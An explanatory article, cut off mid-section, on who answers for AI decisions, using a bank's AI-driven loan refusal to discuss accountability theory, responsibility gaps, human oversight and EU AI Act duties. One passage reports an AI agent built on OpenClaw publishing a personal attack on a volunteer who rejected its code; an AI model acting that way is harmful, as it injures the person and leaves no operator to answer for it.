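# Accountability for AI decisions: who answers for outcomes, and how monitoring roles are funded and protected

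## What it means to answer for an AI system's decision

Accountability for AI decisions concerns who has to explain what an AI system did, justify it, and face the consequences if the justification is poor. Organisations use AI systems to score loan applications, sort job candidates and choose patients for extra care. People decided what each system should aim at, trained it, sold it, installed it and chose how much weight to give its scores or recommendations. When the result harms someone, any of these people might have to answer for it, and each can usually blame another.

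Law, moral philosophy and public administration all study what it means to answer for a decision, but they do not share a vocabulary. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens points out that French, German, Spanish and Japanese, among other languages, have no exact equivalent of "accountability" and do not separate it from "responsibility". English has both words, but its speakers use them interchangeably.

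### A refused loan

A woman applies to her bank for a loan. Her income fell last year while she was on parental leave. The bank runs her application through a lending product that returns a green, yellow or red signal. A vendor built the product on a general-purpose AI model that another company trained. A senior executive at the bank approved the purchase, and the financial regulator permits banks to use such products. The signal is red, and a loan officer tells her that the bank has turned her down.

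A developer is an organisation that builds an AI model or system (the term in EU law is "provider"). The vendor is also a developer because it built the lending system, though not the model inside it. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work.

| Who | Knows | Controls | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How it trained and tested the model; nothing about this bank's customers | Training data, built-in limits, terms of use | Fees for use of the model |
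| Vendor | How the product turns an application into a colour; only part of how the model works | What the product predicts, and the tests before sale | Licence income |
| Bank | Its customers, loan losses and refusal rates; often only part of how the product works | Whether to use the product, where the cut-offs lie, which cases a person reviews | Faster decisions, lower staff costs |
| Executive | What the vendor and the bank's own staff put in front of her | The purchase and the money for checking it | Credit for the savings |
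| Loan officer | The applicant's circumstances and the colour, but not the reasons for it | What goes into the form, and whether to query a result | A little time |
| Regulator | What firms report and what its inspectors find | Rules, permissions and penalties | No revenue from the loan; a reputation for a sound market |
| Applicant | Her own finances, seldom the reason for the refusal | The accuracy of her form, and whether to complain | The loan, if she gets it |

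The traffic-light example comes from real practice. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a study by the German internet research institute HIIG, describes how an outside credit bureau typically makes the initial check and the bank's model then turns the bureau's score into a colour. Only yellow cases go to a risk analyst. Front-desk staff see the scores but cannot decide a clear case. One adviser recalled assuming that parents on leave could never get a mortgage, until a caseworker said to process the application by hand. An applicant with a red signal may never reach a caseworker who could do this. The researchers also found that no person or institution had a full view of the process, and that some staff did not know whether their system used AI at all.

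Most of the systems in that study still ran on fixed if-then rules, so a lender with a general-purpose model inside its product is somewhat ahead of common practice. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms, conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). A third of the AI uses that firms reported already came from third parties, 17% relied on foundation models (large models that others build on), and only 2% made decisions with full autonomy. These figures are two years old, but the two authorities have since opened a new survey and expect results by the end of 2026, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026).

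In this case, different people know the relevant facts, control the decision and gain from it. Only the loan officer has heard about the parental leave, and she cannot override a red signal. Letting her override it might help less than one would hope. In an EU Policy Lab (2025) study, banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany made lending and hiring decisions with AI advice. They followed the advice just as readily whether or not the AI's designers had programmed it for fairness.

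The earlier choice of what the system should predict can matter more than anything the bank does. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) describes an American health-risk algorithm, of a type that affects roughly 200 million people a year. Its designers used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for health needs, which skewed access to care against Black patients without anyone having to intend it. Hilbert argues that every layer of a machine-learning system results from somebody's choice, so a court can trace the choices and grade each party's responsibility by what it knew or should have known. Tracing identifies who contributed to the refusal, but it does not settle who owes the applicant an explanation before the tracing is done.

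### Cause, responsibility, accountability, liability

Suppose you break a friend's Ming vase because a running child knocked you into it. You were part of the cause, but you had no control over what happened, so your friend has no ground to blame you. This example comes from *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), a philosophical paper on criminal law. The loan officer's position is similar, because she delivered the refusal but could not have changed it to an acceptance.

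Moral responsibility requires more than having helped cause an outcome. Most accounts share three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) sets out: the person had some control over the outcome, could have known what might follow, and was free to act otherwise. The loan officer does not meet the control condition. The model developer may not meet the knowledge condition, since it knew nothing about this bank's customers. The executive is harder to excuse, because she bought the system without asking for test results and could have found out what they showed. Sometimes harm occurs and no one seems to meet the conditions, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

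Accountability is a duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who can question it and impose consequences. The duty applies before anyone has established blame. If I drive into your parked car, you can expect an explanation from me before either of us knows whether I was at fault. Perhaps I swerved to miss a child, or the steering failed although I had looked after the car. Either explanation would clear me of blame, but I would still owe it to you, and walking off without giving it would be a separate wrong. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* uses this example to distinguish being answerable from being blameworthy. In the same way, the bank owes the applicant an answer even if its refusal turns out to be sound.

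Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or a penalty for harm or a breach of law, and legislators can impose it on people who did nothing morally wrong. English law, for example, has made it an offence to let polluting matter into controlled waters, even for someone who could not reasonably have known they were doing so. The Food Safety Act 1990 is less strict. The prosecution has to prove only that a shopkeeper sold unsafe food, but she escapes conviction if she proves that she took all reasonable precautions. Critics say that such rules make innocent people prove their innocence. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* replies that defendants already have to produce evidence for a plea such as self-defence, and that ordinary morality also expects someone who breaks a vase to explain themselves. Under a similar lending law, an applicant would have to prove only that the bank turned her down.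 The bank would then have to prove that it took all reasonable precautions against wrongful refusals, such as testing the product. This approach is attractive where the bank holds the evidence and the applicant has only a letter.

Compensating someone for a decision can also prevent it from being explained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the work of the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who warned that people looking for who is liable tend to stop once they find someone to pay, so nobody else has to answer for their part. If the bank compensates the applicant and the case closes, the vendor never has to explain why its product treats a year of leave as a sign of risk, and other banks keep using it.

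### Bovens's definition, element by element

In political talk, "accountability" can mean almost anything good. Bovens defined it in 2007 as an arrangement in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a particular forum, the forum can question the actor and judge the answer, and the actor may face consequences. His later *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes this mechanism, which either exists or does not, from accountability as a virtue, a quality people praise in officials.

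**The actor** can be a person or an organisation, but not the software. The blog post *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), from the American Philosophical Association, reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation warning that a computer cannot be held accountable and must therefore never make a management decision. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that an AI system cannot be held accountable because nobody can sue, fine or imprison it, and it cannot take a punishment to heart. Some legal scholars have proposed making AI systems themselves liable, but on this view the forum would be left with an actor that cannot face consequences.

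The word "autonomous" obscures who answers for an AI system's decision because it has two meanings. Medsker and Virmani (2026) observe in *The accountability vacuum* that engineers use it for a system that runs without step-by-step direction, while moral philosophers use it for a being that can bind itself to principles. A company that blames a failure on its system's autonomy uses the philosophers' meaning to excuse the people who made choices about a system that is autonomous in the engineers' sense. In one case that Nguyen and colleagues examined, an agent running on the open-source software OpenClaw published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. For over a week nobody could identify the person operating the agent, so the volunteer had no one to hold accountable.

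**The forum** must be a specific person or body, such as a court, a regulator, an ombudsman, a parliamentary committee or a professional tribunal. For this reason, Bovens insists that transparency alone is not accountability. A bank that posts its AI principles on its website informs the public, but that doesn't make it answerable to anyone in particular. Forums also apply different standards. A court might ask whether a loan refusal was lawful, while a banking supervisor might ask whether the AI product predicts losses.

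Two papers disagree about where the applicant belongs. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the affected public as a third party beside the actor and the forum, whereas *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) places those who suffered harm, or their representatives, within the forum. As a third party, she depends on a regulator to take up her case. She can question the bank herself if she is part of the forum, but she would still need a court or an ombudsman to back her because she cannot fine anybody.

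**The duty to explain** may be formal, informal or self-imposed, as in the accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026. It covers the actor's conduct, not only the software's output. The bank can be asked why the product returned red, but also why it bought this product, what it tested beforehand, and why no analyst looks at red cases. Its answers depend on evidence from the time. *Accountability Capture* (2025) therefore treats records as supporting accountability when they help someone give an account to a forum, which excludes logs that no forum can ever see.

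Questions, judgement and consequences complete the accountability relationship. Bovens argues that an actor who faces no possible consequence is only volunteering information, though some scholars think reporting and debate suffice. The consequence need not be a fine, and the forum need not impose it. A forum with a veto can block or amend the decision, publicity can end a career, and an ombudsman can expose a bad practice and leave parliament to apply pressure.

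Accountability in this sense applies after a decision has been made. Testing the lending product before launch is a form of control, and it becomes part of accountability when somebody later has to defend the test. But people who expect to be questioned tend to prepare, and much of the practical value of accountability comes from that preparation. People who expect punishment can also learn to shift blame, so it matters how the accountability arrangement is designed.

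### The parts and how they depend on each other

Accountability for AI has to begin with dividing duties among the developer, the vendor and the bank. Within a company, an accountable executive is a named senior person who must answer for a defined area, whoever did the work in it. A monitoring team is made up of staff assigned and paid to check how an AI system behaves and whether its safeguards work, and it needs a budget that the people it checks cannot simply cut. Many banks arrange these duties in a three lines model, in which operating staff manage risk, a separate function challenges them, and internal audit checks both. The board sits above all three and needs the power to stop a system. An external auditor examines the company's claims and controls using non-public information. Incident reports, records and protection for staff who speak up get bad news to people who can act on it.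 Ministers, officials and regulators answer for what they bought or allowed.

Naming an executive is the easiest of these steps, and the Bank of England survey suggests it guarantees little. Of the firms using AI, 84% had an accountable person for their AI framework. Yet 46% of firms using or planning to use AI said they only partly understood the technology, largely because it came from third parties. Most firms also named three or more accountable persons or bodies. In the loan case, the executive could truthfully tell the regulator that the vendor never told her how the product treats parental leave, and the regulator would have an accountable person but no explanation.

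The person accountable for an AI system's decision might lack the power to act. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) distinguishes the authority to approve an action from accountability for it, and different people can hold them. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "nominal responsibility" for cases where the person formally accountable cannot intervene in practice. Their evidence for it is thin (six of more than five hundred coded passages from papers and interviews), but it is easy to see how this could happen.

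A monitoring team can fail for the same reason. Suppose the bank's team notices that refusals have doubled among applicants returning from leave. If it can only write a memo to the department that bought the product, which has a savings target to meet, the refusals continue and the memo becomes evidence in a later lawsuit. If the team has authority but no records of past decisions, it might stop the product and still be unable to say which customers' applications should be reviewed again.

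The auditor is limited by what she can access. She can confirm from public documents that the bank has a fairness policy, but she has to run test applications that differ only in the year of leave to find out whether the product follows it. She may then need the vendor's design files or the developer's model to learn why the results differ. Hilbert describes similar difficulties for plaintiffs in court, since probing a system's inputs and outputs takes expertise and money, and the better evidence is inside proprietary systems. Even an auditor who gets this evidence needs to report to someone who can order a change.

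The regulator that questions the bank must also answer to a forum. Maddock-Jones reported in *FCA, Treasury and BoE failing to manage AI risks to financial markets* that the House of Commons Treasury Committee judged the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury to be exposing the public and the financial system to potentially serious harm through their positions on AI. Breeden (2026) replied as the Bank's deputy governor on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She agreed with the committee that AI would have broad and probably lasting effects on finance, but rejected its charge that the Bank was waiting to see what happened.

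## How responsibility gets lost among many people

If a loan applicant asks who refused her, the bank can truthfully name half a dozen parties, and each can truthfully say that its own part was small. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it.

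### The problem of many hands

Thompson argued in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that holding the person at the top responsible can fail in two ways. That person may have had no way to prevent the harm, which makes the sanction unfair, or may "take responsibility" in public and lose nothing by it. Holding only the organisation responsible treats everyone inside it as equally guilty or equally excused, whatever each of them did. Thompson does not object to fining an organisation such as a bank, but he thinks individuals should be held responsible too.

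Thompson thinks individuals can answer for more than people usually suppose, provided we stop accepting certain excuses. People often say "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". In an organisation this is often true, because staff are replaceable. Yet if it excuses the executive who bought the lending product, it also excuses every colleague who would have bought it in her place, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other action been there to produce the same result. Describing the harm narrowly also helps. Perhaps no single person caused "unfair lending" at the bank, but somebody decided that no analyst would look at red cases.

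Ignorance does not excuse an official who arranged not to know or neglected to find out. The executive has no excuse if she should have expected the product to make mistakes of this kind, even if she did not foresee that it would penalise parental leave. She might have had reason to expect them, for example, because she had set the vendor a deadline that left little time for testing.

Even after a thorough search for the individuals responsible for an oil spill or a financial crisis, their combined faults may look small next to the damage. Thompson proposes appointing people in advance to watch how the organisation works and to change it, or recommend changes, where it is badly designed. If nobody was checking red cases, these overseers should have noticed, and everyone will know to blame them. They need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because the best information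 tends to come from friends within the organisation. Thompson admits the irony of adding more people to solve a problem caused by having too many involved.

The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 proposed reforms of the FBI, the CIA and other bodies but declined to judge any individual official. A co-chair later explained that a list of bad actors "would have blown the commission apart". Thompson finds the political calculation understandable but thinks such a report is a poor guide for later decision-makers.

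Software involves even more people. Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that computing creates four barriers to accountability: the involvement of "many hands", the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and terms of use that let companies own software without being liable for it. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, she and three colleagues applied the list to machine learning. Some people define the task, others choose a type of model, others train many versions and keep the one with the best score, and others monitor it in use. At the lending vendor, one group might have chosen prompt repayment as the thing to predict, another might have used past data that included few parents on leave, and a third might have kept the version with the best average accuracy. Each of these choices is defensible on its own. People at another company made a similar series of choices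 when they built the general-purpose model inside the product.

Machine learning also gives the bug excuse a new form. Nissenbaum and her colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector that its developers expect to be right 94% of the time. When it misses a tumour, they can say the miss was among the 6% of cases they expected it to get wrong. A vendor of lending software could say the same about a wrongly refused loan, although average accuracy does not show whether the errors fall mostly on parents returning from leave.

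### Whether learning machines leave a responsibility gap

In all these cases somebody knew, or could have found out, what the system would do. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the programmer and philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this is no longer true of learning machines. His argument rests on the control condition for moral responsibility. The manufacturer of an ordinary product transfers control to the user through the operating manual. You are responsible if a candle burns down your house during normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

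A machine that keeps learning after its sale does not fit this scheme. Matthias describes a lift system in an office tower that adapts to traffic by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. Nobody in the building told the lift to do this. The manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory and could not learn without making errors. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will fall, but that does not help the executive. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody has enough control over some harms to be justly blamed for them.

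The argument is strongest for systems that keep learning in use, which a lending product does not have to do. The vendor can freeze a trained version, and the bank can run thousands of invented applications through it before using it on customers. Matthias is right that nobody can read what a neural network has learned directly from the network, but he accepts that people can infer it from tests. A vendor that never tested how its product handled parental leave did not know, but could have found out fairly easily.

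Critics of the responsibility gap reply that people chose to build and use the system. An editorial in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2021) makes this point about the British algorithm that set school-leavers' grades. The algorithm almost certainly did what its designers had specified, yet the public blamed the algorithm, and the people who had specified it kept their positions. On this view, the executive controlled whether an unpredictable product would make refusals at all, even though she did not control this particular one. Matthias partly agrees in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly warning of the dangers.

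The reply is weaker when everyone was careful. Suppose the vendor ran every reasonable test, the bank repeated them, and the product still wrongly rejected an applicant. Using a beneficial system that sometimes errs is not obviously a fault, so there may be nobody to blame.

Maximilian Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that there is still somebody to question. A person can owe an explanation without being to blame, like the driver who hits a parked car. According to Kiener, a person is answerable for a harm if they contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. In his AI example, Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car crashes only because the software's mistake and the tyres' poor grip combine, and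 Carol and Dan both owe the victims an explanation.

If everyone in this position is counted, there is too much responsibility rather than too little, which Kiener calls "responsibility abundance". Questioning everyone is impractical, and picking out a few is arbitrary. He suggests that the problem eases if someone takes responsibility voluntarily, because others can then hold that person to account without injustice. This will not satisfy someone who wants to know whom to blame, because Carol and Dan are blameless. Kiener replies that such critics need to show why we would still need blame if people reliably answered for what they did.

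John Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that gaps exist and argues that some are welcome. Matthias has turned to the question of power, telling The Irish Times in 2023 that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple. The philosophical dispute matters less to the loan applicant than it first appears, because all sides leave room for asking the vendor and the bank to explain themselves, and she lacks someone who has to do it.

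### The volunteer's dilemma

Kiener's solution needs somebody to step forward, and a simple game called the volunteer's dilemma shows why people may wait for each other. Suppose ten employees notice that refusals have doubled among applicants returning from leave. Any of them can report it, but whoever does loses c (through an awkward meeting, perhaps a delayed promotion). If anyone reports, all ten gain b, because they all want the bank to avoid a scandal. Since b is larger than c, an employee would report if they knew the others would stay silent, but would rather keep quiet if they expected a colleague to report.

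If the employees cannot coordinate and all reason alike, each of them stays silent with the same probability q. In equilibrium, reporting and silence must be equally attractive, since otherwise everyone would choose the better of the two. With n employees, the calculation runs as follows:

- Reporting yields b − c for certain.
- Silence yields b unless the other n − 1 are all silent too, so on average it is worth b(1 − q^(n−1)).
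- Setting the two equal gives q^(n−1) = c/b, and so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).
- The chance that all n stay silent is q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

| Number of witnesses | Nobody reports, c/b = 0.05 | Nobody reports, c/b = 0.2 | Nobody reports, c/b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25% | 4% | 25% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 13% | 42% |
| 10 | 3.6% | 17% | 46% |

When a witness's loss from reporting (c) is a fifth of the benefit (b), each of two witnesses reports 80% of the time, and both stay silent 4% of the time. With ten witnesses, each reports only 16% of the time, and all ten stay silent about 17% of the time. Adding witnesses does not make any of them better off, because each one's expected gain remains b − c.

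Now suppose the bank announces that Ana is the person who reports problems with refusals. Her colleagues expect her to act, so they keep quiet. She expects their silence and reports the problem, because b is larger than c. Nobody would gain by acting differently, so this is another equilibrium of the same game. The announcement changes what the staff expect of each other but leaves b and c the same, and the chance that nobody reports a problem falls from 17% to zero. Ana gets b − c, the same as she could expect before, and her nine colleagues now get the full b.

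The game leaves out a good deal. The people who gain most from a report are the applicants, so the benefit to an employee may be smaller than the cost. In that case naming Ana achieves nothing unless the bank also penalises her silence or lowers the cost of speaking up. The table suggests that cutting the cost from a fifth of the benefit to a twentieth would lower the chance that ten witnesses all stay silent from 17% to under 4%. The game also assumes that Ana knows about the problem and that somebody with authority will act on a single report. Once she has the job, her colleagues can stop looking for problems. If she is away, overworked or afraid more than about 17% of the time, the bank would have done better with ten witnesses and nobody named.

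### Measuring each approver's responsibility

The volunteer's dilemma concerns people who might prevent a harm. In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern proposed a measure for people who helped to cause one, called the degree of responsibility. If someone's action was one of the causes of an outcome, her degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of changes that would have made her action decisive. Someone whose action was not a cause has degree 0.

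If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of his voters is decisive, so k = 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If he wins by 11 to 0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote decided the result, so k = 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. In his later *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Halpern gives 1/501 for a voter in a 1,001 to 0 victory and warns that the measure does not behave like probability. For instance, the degrees in the 6 to 5 election add up to six rather than one.

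Suppose five managers all approve the release of the lending product, and the release turns out to be a mistake. Each manager's degree of responsibility depends on the approval rule.

| Rule for release | Changes needed (k) | Each manager's degree |
|---|---|---|
| All five must approve, so anyone can block it | 0 | 1 |
| A majority decides | 2 | 1/3 |
| One approval is enough | 4 | 1/5 |
| The executive alone decides; approvals are advisory | None would make a manager decisive | 0 |

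A long chain of approvals does not have to dilute responsibility. If each of five managers could have stopped a release, each is fully responsible for it, even if the burden felt shared. If their approvals were only advisory, the executive is responsible, and the five signatures on the form give a false impression of who decided.

This calculation treats the facts as known. For people who acted under uncertainty, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person would expect to have, given what she believed. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) gives the example of a firing squad in which ten marksmen fire, but only one has a live bullet and none knows who. The one with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10.

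A manager with a veto who saw a one-in-ten chance that the product would wrongly refuse parents has a degree of blame of 1/10. A colleague who never asked about it might have put the chance near zero and would then be blamed less, which gives managers a reason not to ask. A regulator could avoid this by using the probability a careful manager would have estimated, in line with Thompson's view of negligent ignorance. Neither measure takes account of duty. Thompson observes that an oil executive's failures may contribute less to a disaster than those of the crew on the rig, but can still rank among its most important causes if he neglected his duty.

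### The moral crumple zone

Blame often falls on the person closest to the failure. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

Advice to name a person accountable for every AI decision can cause responsibility to get lost. SmarterArticles' blog post *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a panel of 29 AI experts convened by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group in September 2026. Of the panel, 72% agreed that governance will fail if it treats AI agents as autonomous decision makers. The organisers recommended naming a human accountable for every decision, and also spreading responsibility across developers, deployers and the people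 who decided how to use the system. As the blog post points out, it is far easier to name someone than to divide responsibility in a way that works, and a court or a newspaper will look for a name first.

For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who had regularly used a decision-support system for at least three months. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance, and five in management roles or workplaces run with management software. Each interview took about an hour and a half at the person's workplace, where they demonstrated and discussed the system. The researchers then compared who made the decision, who could challenge it, who had to explain it and who bore the consequences when it went wrong.

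In the cases studied, AI played three roles. In healthcare it was an assistant that flagged anomalies or suggested diagnoses, while the clinician made the decision and answered for it. In finance it was an arbiter that approved or refused loans, and bank staff had to explain the result to customers. In the management cases it acted as a manager, because everyone came to be expected to follow its schedules and recommendations. A recruiting director said, "If you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team."

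The finance workers were in much the same position as the loan officer. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said of her customers. A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations. One got a loan and the other didn't, and he could only tell the second that he was sorry. Two branch managers thought the system had misjudged customers who went bankrupt after a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance, but they had little means of giving it that feedback. Lee and colleagues call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry," in which the worker still has to answer for an outcome that the AI system now has the power to decide.

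Sixteen interviews cannot show how common this is. Each role also occurred mainly in one industry, so the study cannot separate the effect of being an arbiter from the effect of working in a bank. The researchers did not speak to the executives who bought the systems, who may have given staff more discretion than the staff realised. But the study shows that a worker can come to represent a decision to customers without any scandal or lawsuit, because customers have nobody else to ask.

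### Whether human overseers can do what policy asks

Many policies on government algorithms require a person to oversee the system's decisions. Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that people often cannot do what such policies ask, so the policies don't prevent harm, and they create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt an inaccurate or unfair algorithm, point to the official who reviews its output, and avoid the question of whether it should have adopted the algorithm at all.

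The EU Policy Lab experiment, in which professionals followed AI advice whether or not its designers had programmed it for fairness, supports him.

Volume is another obstacle. If the product makes 2,000 decisions a day and a careful review takes ten minutes, two analysts working eight hours each without a break can review 96 of them, fewer than one in twenty. If the bank asks them to sign off all 2,000, they can't carefully review most of what they sign off. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues that once AI agents produce decisions faster than people can check them, nobody both authorises a decision and understands it, even though everyone follows the correct procedure. Better models and more automated testing may raise the volume at which this happens, but they do not restore anyone's personal responsibility. A 2026 feature on AIhub likewise warns that agents act faster than human overseers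 can intervene. Both are arguments about how such systems work, and neither measures how often reviewers fail. Matthias described a version of the problem in 2004, arguing that nobody would need a cancer-detecting machine if an expert were available to check its every diagnosis.

Some newer evidence points the other way. The clinicians Lee and colleagues interviewed saw checking and overriding the AI system as a normal part of their work. The branch managers noticed circumstances that the lending system had missed, but they had no means to correct it. SmarterArticles also reports a multi-year field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, which Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić described in Harvard Business Review in July 2026. Where employees could not keep learning from the people they explained AI decisions to, the duty to explain tended to turn into pressure to accept the AI system's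 answer. Perhaps employees who can keep learning retain more of their own judgement. None of this research measured how many errors people caught, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment. It suggests that some overseers can be useful if they have time, relevant knowledge and the power to change a result, but a policy that only requires a human reviewer doesn't guarantee any of these.

*The Responsibility Vacuum* gives organisations three options: slow the system to a pace people can check, make someone responsible for decisions in bulk, or let the system run by itself and accept liability for what it does. The bank could send its analysts only as many red cases each day as they can read properly, and hold back the rest. Or it could make one person answer for the monthly pattern of refusals. That person would have a better chance of noticing the trouble with parental leave, because each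 refusal looks reasonable until someone compares a few hundred of them.

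## Dividing responsibility between developers, deployers and users

Someone at the bank who answers for the monthly pattern of refusals might notice that the lending product penalises parental leave, but she could not fix it. Only the vendor can change what the product predicts, and it may need help from the company that trained the underlying model. Lawmakers can assign duties to each organisation in advance, or they can let courts decide who pays after someone is harmed. The European Union has written detailed duties into law, while the United States relies mainly on its courts.

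### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, imposes heavy duties for high-risk uses of AI, including scoring a person's creditworthiness. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the Act's word for a developer. In the loan case, the provider is the vendor, because it sells the finished lending system. The duties listed in activeMind.legal's *Article 16* include running a quality management system, keeping technical documentation, and keeping the product's automatic logs where the vendor controls them. Before the first sale, the vendor must also check the product against the Act's requirements, a process called a conformity assessment. For credit scoring, the vendor can do this itself.

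A bank that deploys a vendor's AI product has fewer duties than the vendor. *Article 26* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires the bank to follow the vendor's instructions, monitor how the product performs and appoint people to oversee it. If the bank has reason to think the product is a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must tell the vendor and the authorities and stop using it.

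| Matter | Vendor (provider) | Bank (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Builds in the controls and explains them | Appoints competent people with authority to use them |
| Data | Answers for the training data | Answers for the data it enters, as far as it controls them |
| Records | Keeps technical documentation, and logs under its control | Keeps logs under its control for at least six months |
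| A dangerous fault | Corrects or withdraws the product | Suspends use and reports the fault |
| The applicant | Has no direct dealings with her | Tells her that it used a high-risk AI system |

A separate article gives a person harmed by an AI decision the right to an explanation from the deployer. A loan applicant whom a bank turns down can therefore ask the bank for an explanation without first working out which company caused the refusal.

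Human oversight depends on both the vendor and the bank. The vendor decides what an overseer can see and do, for example by building in a button that sends a red case to an analyst. The bank has to appoint people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" to use it. The loan officer would not qualify, because she has no authority over a red signal. But the Act leaves the bank free to organise its own staff, and Article 26 sets no minimum number of cases for an overseer to read. A bank with two competent analysts and 2,000 decisions a day might comply with the Act and still have the false sense of security that Green warned about.

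Banks also get an exception. They meet the duty to monitor the product if they comply with the internal governance rules in financial services law. The Act therefore adds less for a lender than for an employer that scores job candidates, and the quality of the bank's monitoring will depend largely on its financial supervisor.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

A bank can take on the vendor's whole list of duties without building anything. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, this happens in any of three situations:

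- The bank puts its own name on the vendor's product, for instance to offer it to smaller lenders. (A contract can still leave the provider's duties with the vendor.)
- It substantially modifies the product, perhaps by retraining it on its own past loans.
- It takes a system that was not high-risk, such as an assistant it bought for drafting letters, and turns it to a high-risk purpose, such as scoring applicants.

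An organization can easily repurpose an assistant by accident. If a department at a bank starts using one to rank loan applications, it may make the bank a provider without the legal department knowing.

When the bank becomes the provider, the original developer stops being the provider of that system but has to help the bank. The 2026 amendments to the Act specify that this help includes enough technical documentation to judge compliance, a warning about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The developer has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. Any developer of a general-purpose assistant therefore has a reason to say so in its terms. A bank that overlooks this term takes on all of a provider's obligations, with no right under this article to the documents it would need to meet them.

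A vendor that builds on somebody else's model is better placed, because the vendor and the model's developer must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the developer will supply. Companies that publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Some boundaries are still unclear. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, noted in June that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on what counts as a substantial modification.

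None of these high-risk duties applies to the vendor or the bank yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties for credit scoring, hiring and similar uses now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products on 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, so the company that trained the model inside the lending product already has duties under the Act.

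### Contracts and indemnities

Companies also divide responsibility among themselves by contract, usually through an indemnity, which is a promise by one company to repay another for specified losses. Suppose the bank has to pay $3 million to applicants whom the product wrongly refused, and its contract caps the vendor's indemnity at one year's licence fees, or $500,000. The vendor pays that sum and the bank bears the other $2.5 million. If the vendor has gone out of business, the bank bears the full $3 million.

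The applicants' claim stays at $3 million throughout, because they did not sign the contract. The American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, in an analysis summarised by PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), stresses that these arrangements "do not bind consumers or regulators". Courts may also scrutinise a disclaimer from a company that in practice designed or controlled the system.

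Ideally, an indemnity would put the cost on the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply, which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the "cheapest cost avoider." If the vendor could have found the problem with parental leave in a week of testing, it should pay, because then it will run the test next time. In practice, who pays also depends on bargaining power. A large model developer can refuse to negotiate its standard terms, and a small vendor that needs the model will accept them.

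A bank that bargains only over money may regret it, because an indemnity covers its losses without revealing why the product returned a red result. Nissenbaum saw the same problem with compensation. The bank also needs the right to see test results and to be told in advance when the vendor replaces the underlying model. These terms are a disadvantage for the vendor because they expose its weaknesses to a customer.

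### Negligence, product liability and agency

A person who has suffered harm can usually try several legal routes, and each asks a different question about the companies involved.

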